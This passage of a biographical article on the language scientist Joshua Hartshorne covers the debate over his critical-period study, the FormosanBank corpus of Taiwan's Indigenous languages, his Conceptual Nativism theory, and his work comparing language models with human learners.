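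Hartshorne addressed Frank's points with Tony Chen, a recent Boston College undergraduate. Their 2021 paper, *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, added 461,903 people who had taken the quiz since, for a total of 1,131,401. They re-scored the answers with item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and how difficult and informative each question is. They also replaced the learning-rate curve, because the original formula tended to produce sharp drops and might have created one artificially. The new curve joined two S-shaped pieces and could fit a smooth decline as easily as a sharp drop.

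They defined the critical age as the point at which the learning rate has fallen to 95% of its starting value. With the new curve and scoring, it was 17.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.0 to 18.6. The other three combinations of old and new methods gave between 18.0 and 18.3. The new analysis deals well with the worries about the margin of error and the shape of the curve, but a confidence interval covers only sampling error. The analysis still assumed a finite grammar, the same critical age for every part of grammar, and no effect of the first language, and it still gave every group of learners the same curve.

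A few months later, van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) dropped that last assumption in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*. They refitted the 2018 data separately for each group, comparing the original model, which has a break in the learning rate, with one in which the rate declines continuously. The continuous model fit better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people who had begun early in an immersion setting. The model with a break fit better only for non-immersion learners, with the break at age 18.6, and later immersion learners, at 19.0. The researchers called the single critical age of 17.4 artificial and attributed the two later breaks to schooling.

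How much this undermines the original claim depends on how informative each group's data are. Monolinguals all start at birth, so their age and their years of experience are the same number. When their progress slows, it is hard to say whether they are learning less well or have little left to learn. The same problem applies to people who grew up bilingual. A smooth curve may fit these groups best because their data contain little information about a change at 17. Data from late starters contain more, and the reanalysis also found a break for them, about a year later than the original one. But this means that the break in the 2018 model probably comes mostly from late starters, and that the model assumed rather than showed that native speakers go through the same change.

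Hartshorne published a rebuttal, "No evidence that age affects different bilingual learner groups differently", in *Language Development Research* in 2024. Even if different models fit different groups best, the groups may not differ, because the best-fitting model can change by chance when each sample is smaller and its ages are unevenly spread. For much the same reason, the 2018 paper did not include separate models for each native language.

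Some of the disagreement is about the definition of "critical period". Van der Slik and colleagues deny that the breaks come from cognitive development, so they don't count them as evidence of a critical period. Hartshorne's definition leaves the cause open, so a drop at 18 caused entirely by the end of schooling would still count. The 2018 paper had already named leaving school as a possible cause and suggested testing this by comparing countries, or students on different educational tracks within a country. If the break moves with the age at which people leave full-time education, that would strongly support the schooling explanation.

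It is also unclear how much the first language matters. Chen and Hartshorne wondered whether a Spanish speaker could start English later than a Mandarin speaker and do as well, but even their sample didn't have enough data to test this. Three of the 2021 critics, Schepens, van Hout and van der Slik, studied the Dutch exam scores of 56,024 adult immigrants with 50 first languages in *Linguistic dissimilarity increases age-related decline in adult language learning* (2022). Scores declined more steeply with age among people whose first language was less like Dutch. Because the study included only adults, it can't show whether ability is level in childhood, but its results suggest that one curve for all learners is too simple.

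### Other work at Boston College

The quiz had needed custom software, and in 2019 Hartshorne and four colleagues described Pushkin, a system for building and running massive online experiments. The paper's title, "A thousand studies for the price of one", refers to the idea that one large dataset can be used to answer many questions. For example, Hartshorne made the critical period data public, so his critics could reanalyse them.

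He also remained interested in replication and brought it into his teaching. In 2019 he and fourteen co-authors published a class project that repeated earlier work on word segmentation, which is finding where one word ends and the next begins in a stream of speech. Adults can do this in an invented language by noticing which syllables tend to follow each other. That year he gave a talk on the approach, "Teaching science by doing science", and in 2022 he followed the project with a meta-analysis of such experiments.

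In 2022, Hartshorne published a paper in *Science* with Aidas Aglinskas and Stefano Anzellotti on brain anatomy in autism. Brains differ in shape for many reasons unrelated to autism, and these differences can hide the ones that are related to it. The three isolated the variation specific to autistic people using contrastive machine learning, which compares two datasets to separate variation found in both from variation found in only one. Hartshorne, Aglinskas and Wei Li later applied the method to the brains of bilinguals and presented the work at conferences in 2023 and 2024.

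In 2023 Hartshorne won a CAREER grant, a National Science Foundation award for early-career researchers, to study intuitive physics, the everyday understanding of how objects move, fall and collide. Semantic bootstrapping depends on this kind of knowledge. At the 2024 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, his group presented one poster on the structure of this knowledge in the mind and another on a model of how it develops.

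## The MGH Institute and work on artificial intelligence, from 2024

In 2024 Hartshorne left Boston College for the MGH Institute of Health Professions, where he is a research associate professor of communication sciences and disorders. The Institute is a school in Boston that trains nurses, physical therapists, speech-language pathologists and other health workers. Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) founded it in 1977, but the two are separate institutions. They are easy to confuse, and *Joshua Hartshorne, Ph.D*, a profile from the American autism research programme SFARI, lists the hospital as his employer.

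Hartshorne's laboratory moved with him and was renamed the Advanced Analytics and AI for Communication Science Group, or AI4CommSci. Several of its students and collaborators are still at Boston College. Hartshorne has long asked why children learn languages so well. Since arriving at the MGH Institute of Health Professions, according to his profile there, he has also wanted to know why some children struggle.

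The "AI" in AI4CommSci's name refers partly to its use of AI as a tool. In *Welcome to the Advanced Analytics & AI for Communication Science Group!*, the group argues that advances in artificial intelligence change what science is possible, and promises to share its methods and software with the field. Its largest project of this kind is a collection of texts and recordings from Taiwan.

### FormosanBank

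Most research on how people learn and process language covers a small number of languages, partly because researchers need a corpus, a searchable collection of text or speech, and most languages don't have one. In *Rapidly building the missing infrastructure for language science* (2024), Hartshorne and his colleagues reported that many of these languages have plenty of texts and recordings, but in forms that researchers can't readily use. They called these "latent corpora".

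Their test case was the Formosan languages, the Indigenous languages of Taiwan. These belong to the Austronesian family, which also includes Malay, Tagalog and Hawaiian, and some are close to extinction. Hartshorne works on the project, FormosanBank, with Emily Prud'hommeaux, a computer scientist at Boston College, and Li-May Sung, a linguist at National Taiwan University. According to AI4CommSci's *Latest News*, he and Prud'hommeaux visited colleagues in Taiwan in January 2024 and met Sung there a year later.

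The material comes from wherever the team could get permission to use it. There are lessons from an educational website, dictionaries, Wikipedia articles, folk stories, a blog, and translations of a presidential apology to Taiwan's Indigenous peoples. For Siraya, the only one of the 17 languages without official recognition, there are Gospel translations that go back to Dutch missionaries of the seventeenth century, and no audio at all. Adding up the counts for each language in FormosanBank's *Corpora* gives these totals:

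| Material | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 7.27 million words | |
| Text with a Mandarin translation | 2.77 million words | 38% of the text |
| Text with an English translation | 630,000 words | 9% of the text |
| Text with word-by-word glosses | 184,000 words | 2.5% of the text |
| Audio | 694 hours | |
| Audio with a transcript | 659 hours | 95% of the audio |

FormosanBank's *Welcome* puts the collection higher, at over 8 million tokens and 730 hours. Tokens often include punctuation marks, which may explain the higher text count but not the higher number of hours.

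The text is spread very unevenly across the languages, with Amis, Sakizaya and Seediq accounting for 62% of the words. Amis alone has 2.1 million, but only about 350,000 of them have a Mandarin translation and 7,561 have glosses, which give the meaning of each part of a word. A linguist who wants to study Amis grammar without knowing Amis therefore has far fewer than 2.1 million words to work with. The audio is spread more evenly. Every language except Siraya has at least 20 hours, and nearly all of it has transcripts, which engineers need to train speech recognition.

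### Finding bad transcripts

Speech recognition could save linguists a lot of typing, but recognizers are trained on recordings paired with transcripts, and the transcripts linguists make in the field are often unreliable. The linguist may not speak the language well, the recording may be poor, or the file may contain notes or half a sentence instead of the full text. A few bad transcripts hardly matter among thousands of hours of English, but they can ruin the result for a language with only two hours of recordings.

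*That doesn't sound right* (Le Ferrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which Hartshorne and Prud'hommeaux co-wrote for the main conference on computational linguistics, proposed a way to find the bad transcripts automatically. A program that can write down the sounds of any language without knowing it produces a rough transcript. The researchers convert this and the linguist's transcript into plain Latin letters, count how many letters they would have to change to turn one into the other, and scale the result so that 1 is a perfect match. If the linguist wrote "kapat" and the program produced "kapot", one letter in five differs and the score is 0.8. The method works because people who devise a spelling for an unwritten language rarely choose letters at random, and will write an "m" sound with something like "m".

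To test the score, the team took good recordings in five languages, including Bunun, Saisiyat and Seediq from FormosanBank, and deliberately corrupted a fifth of the training transcripts. In one version they deleted three random words from each corrupted transcript, in another they cut off the second half, and in a third they replaced it with the transcript of a different recording. They measured how well the score separated corrupted transcripts from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results were 0.89 to 0.98 for swapped transcripts, 0.77 to 0.94 for halved ones and 0.64 to 0.85 for those with missing words. A rival score, based on a speech model trained on English, did worse throughout.

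Next they dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of the transcripts and trained a speech recognizer on the rest. This recognizer made fewer errors than one trained on data filtered with the rival score in 14 of 15 comparisons. The gains were large for swapped transcripts and negligible for missing words. The test was favourable, though, because the team removed exactly the share of transcripts it had corrupted, and a linguist doing fieldwork would not know that share.

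In two hours of fieldwork recordings of Namakura, a language of Vanuatu, only 11% of the lowest-scoring transcripts were accurate, compared with 97% of the highest-scoring ones, and the recognizer kept improving as the team discarded more low-scoring transcripts. In two hours of fieldwork recordings of Thulung Rai, a language of Nepal, 61% of the lowest-scoring transcripts were accurate. Discarding the lowest-scoring 5% improved the recognizer, but discarding more made it worse because this also removed accurate transcripts. The score seems most useful for choosing which transcripts a person should check first.

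### Conceptual Nativism

Hartshorne has also returned to the problem he started with, how a child who knows no words starts to learn language. He and Snedeker, his doctoral adviser, have proposed a general answer in a preprint, *Conceptual Nativism*.

They begin from a split among existing theories. Constructivists think that children start with little more than an ability to learn, an interest in other people and some knowledge of the world. Nativists think that children are born with a rich knowledge of syntax and meaning, and of how the two connect. Hartshorne and Snedeker take something from each side. Their theory has five main claims:

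1. Before infants know any language, they think in rich and abstract structures, similar to the ones linguists use to describe what sentences mean.
2. Infants also have powerful learning abilities that are not specific to language.
3. Children believe that other people's signals convey thoughts, and that these thoughts have the same structure as their own.
4. Children work out syntax from this belief and their general learning abilities, so they don't need to be born knowing any.
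5. The concepts and the learning abilities both evolved before language did. The decisive step in evolution was the insight that makes children try to link their concepts to patterns in what other people say or sign.

Suppose a girl sees a dog chase a cat and hears somebody say so. On this theory, she already thinks of the event as having a chaser and a chased, and she assumes that the speaker does too. So she expects something in the sentence to mark which is which, and after enough sentences she finds it. This is semantic bootstrapping, with an added explanation of why the child looks for the marking. The theory also implies that an animal could have the concepts and learn well but still have no language, because it never has the insight.

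The theory fits the earlier finding that English, Mandarin and Korean speakers divide emotion verbs in much the same way. This could happen if people everywhere think about emotions in the same terms before they learn the words.

Constructivists can accept the fourth claim, which is close to their own view, but they dispute the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism*, an opponent of nativism can answer an argument that some knowledge is innate by showing that learners don't really acquire it, or that their surroundings contain enough information to learn it from. The second answer is a serious objection here, because a ten-month-old has spent ten months watching people push, chase and give things to each other. Even if she divides events into chasers and chased before she can talk, she may have learned to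 do so by watching. In that case, these concepts also come from general learning, and the nativist part of the theory has nothing left to explain.

Language models make the objection harder to dismiss, because they learn syntax and a good deal about meaning without anyone building in the idea of a chaser. But the people who wrote their training text already had human concepts, and a model may recover the structure of those concepts from the text. The models are also trained on far more words than any child hears. They show that a general learner can learn this much from enough text, but not that children learn the same way.

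A committed nativist could object from the other direction that Hartshorne and Snedeker have kept most of the innate structure and merely reclassified it as part of thought. They anticipate this to some extent, and try to separate real disagreements between the theories from differences of wording. In February 2025, Hartshorne presented the theory to a fairly sceptical audience in a talk also titled *Conceptual Nativism*. The talk was part of a series on emergentism, the view that grammar grows out of more general processes. One of the series organizers was Arturo Hernandez, who had written the commentary on the critical period study.

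### "But not current machines"

In AI4CommSci's *Meet our lab members!*, Hartshorne says that he wants to understand "what allows humans, but not current machines, to learn language". Taken literally, the suggestion that current machines don't learn language is hard to defend. Today's language models write fluently in many languages, follow long conversations and usually get pronouns right, so they have learned language if those abilities are enough to qualify as learning it.

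Developers train large language models on trillions of words, thousands of times what a child hears before she speaks well. FormosanBank contains perhaps as much language as one child hears in a few years, split between 17 languages. Nobody could train a fluent model from scratch on that, yet children have learned each of these languages from the talk around them, which suggests that they bring something to learning that the models lack. Hartshorne's theory and its rivals disagree about whether that is a set of concepts, a better way of learning, or a body that can crawl and pick things up.

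In 2023 he gave a talk at Rutgers University called "Why language remains AI-complete and what that means for human cognition". Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it requires general intelligence. The title is in line with his 2015 workshop on language and common sense. Language models have improved enormously since both events, so anyone who still holds this view must argue either that the models are close to general intelligence or that they lack some part of language and their fluency hides the gap. Hartshorne does not appear to have commented publicly on the risks of AI or on government regulation of it.

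### Virtual toddlers

Building a learner is another way to find out what it needs. Hartshorne is part of a project that aims to use a virtual world to grow an artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and reason about as many things as a person can. His main partners are Iris Oved, a philosopher affiliated with his group, and the computer scientists Nikhil Krishnaswamy of Colorado State University and James Pustejovsky of Brandeis University. Oved describes the work as designing virtual toddlers who learn by exploring. The same team contributed to the group's 2024 poster on how children's intuitive physics develops.

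Their first joint paper was a 2023 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, "Neither neural networks nor the language-of-thought alone make a complete game". According to the language-of-thought hypothesis, people think in mental symbols that combine by rules, much as words combine in sentences. This explains why anyone who can think that Al fears Bart can also think that Bart fears Al. A neural network starts without such symbols and learns by adjusting the strength of many small connections. It is very good at tasks that are hard to put into rules, such as telling a cat from a dog. The commentary responded to three philosophers who had called the language of thought the best game in town. Oved and her colleagues agreed that it was part of the best game but argued that nobody could understand it apart from the other parts.

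In 2024 the four published "Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind", which argues for studying minds with simulated creatures in simulated worlds. Philosophers ask, for example, whether two people with identical brains could mean different things by "water" if they lived on different planets and the liquid in the lakes differed chemically between the two. Readers have to rely on their intuitions about such cases, and intuitions differ. In a simulation, researchers could build both planets and inspect each creature's memory and surroundings in full. They would also have to specify details that a story can leave vague.

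The same method could, in principle, test Conceptual Nativism. Researchers could give one virtual toddler, but not another, a built-in distinction between those who act and those acted upon, then let both hear the same sentences. No one can do this with children. The method's weakness is that programmers decide which objects the virtual world contains and what can happen to them. If they fill it with events that have a clear actor and target, the toddler with the built-in distinction will do well for reasons that may not apply in the real world.

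Hartshorne also worked with the same three colleagues on a 2023 conference talk, "Meaning to mean: A precondition for sentience and understanding in large language models", which Krishnaswamy led. The title seems to draw on an old philosophical distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. A parrot's "hello" has a meaning in English, but the parrot may not mean anything by it. A language model's output also has meaning in the first sense. Whether the model means anything by it depends on whether it has anything like an intention to communicate, which a test of fluency can't settle.

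### Pronouns again

Hartshorne's verb research gives a more practical way to compare models with people. In 2021 he, Tianhu Chen and Timothy O'Donnell looked for verb meaning and sentence structure in contextual word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each word in context. In 2025 and 2026 he studied whether large language models have the same pronoun biases as people.

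Other researchers have used implicit causality for the same purpose, with mixed results. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models share a difference between how people interpret pronouns and how they produce them. When people read "he" after "Al feared Bart because", the verb strongly affects whom they take "he" to be. When they write the rest of the sentence, their choice between "he" and a name depends much more on whether they are referring to the subject. Some of the models showed the same difference. Larger models were more likely to show it, but the results also depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

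The models did less well in *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs as a tool for benchmarking LLM discourse capabilities* (2025). Only the largest single-language model, a German one with 6.4 billion parameters, came closer to the human pattern of whom to mention next. People who continue such a sentence also tend to explain the event, but none of the models showed this tendency. These models were small by current standards, so the findings are weak evidence about today's best systems. Together with the size effect that Lam and colleagues found, they suggest that the bias emerges as models grow.

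This supports neither side in the old argument about where the bias comes from. A model that picks Bart after "feared" may have learned what the verb means or what sort of people others fear, since its training text contains information about both. A better test would be to give models scenarios like those of the 2019 study, which reversed the usual link between strength and winning, and see whether they change their answers as people did.

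Hartshorne's other recent studies concern vision-language models, which handle pictures as well as text, and whether using chatbots helps people learn a second language. The chatbot question follows fairly directly from the critical period work, because a chatbot could give non-immersion learners conversation practice at any hour. In the 2018 model, this might raise E, the amount of useful English a learner gets, without changing how the ability to learn falls with age. Keen students probably chat more and would have learned more anyway, so a convincing answer would need an experiment that randomly assigns people to use a chatbot or not.
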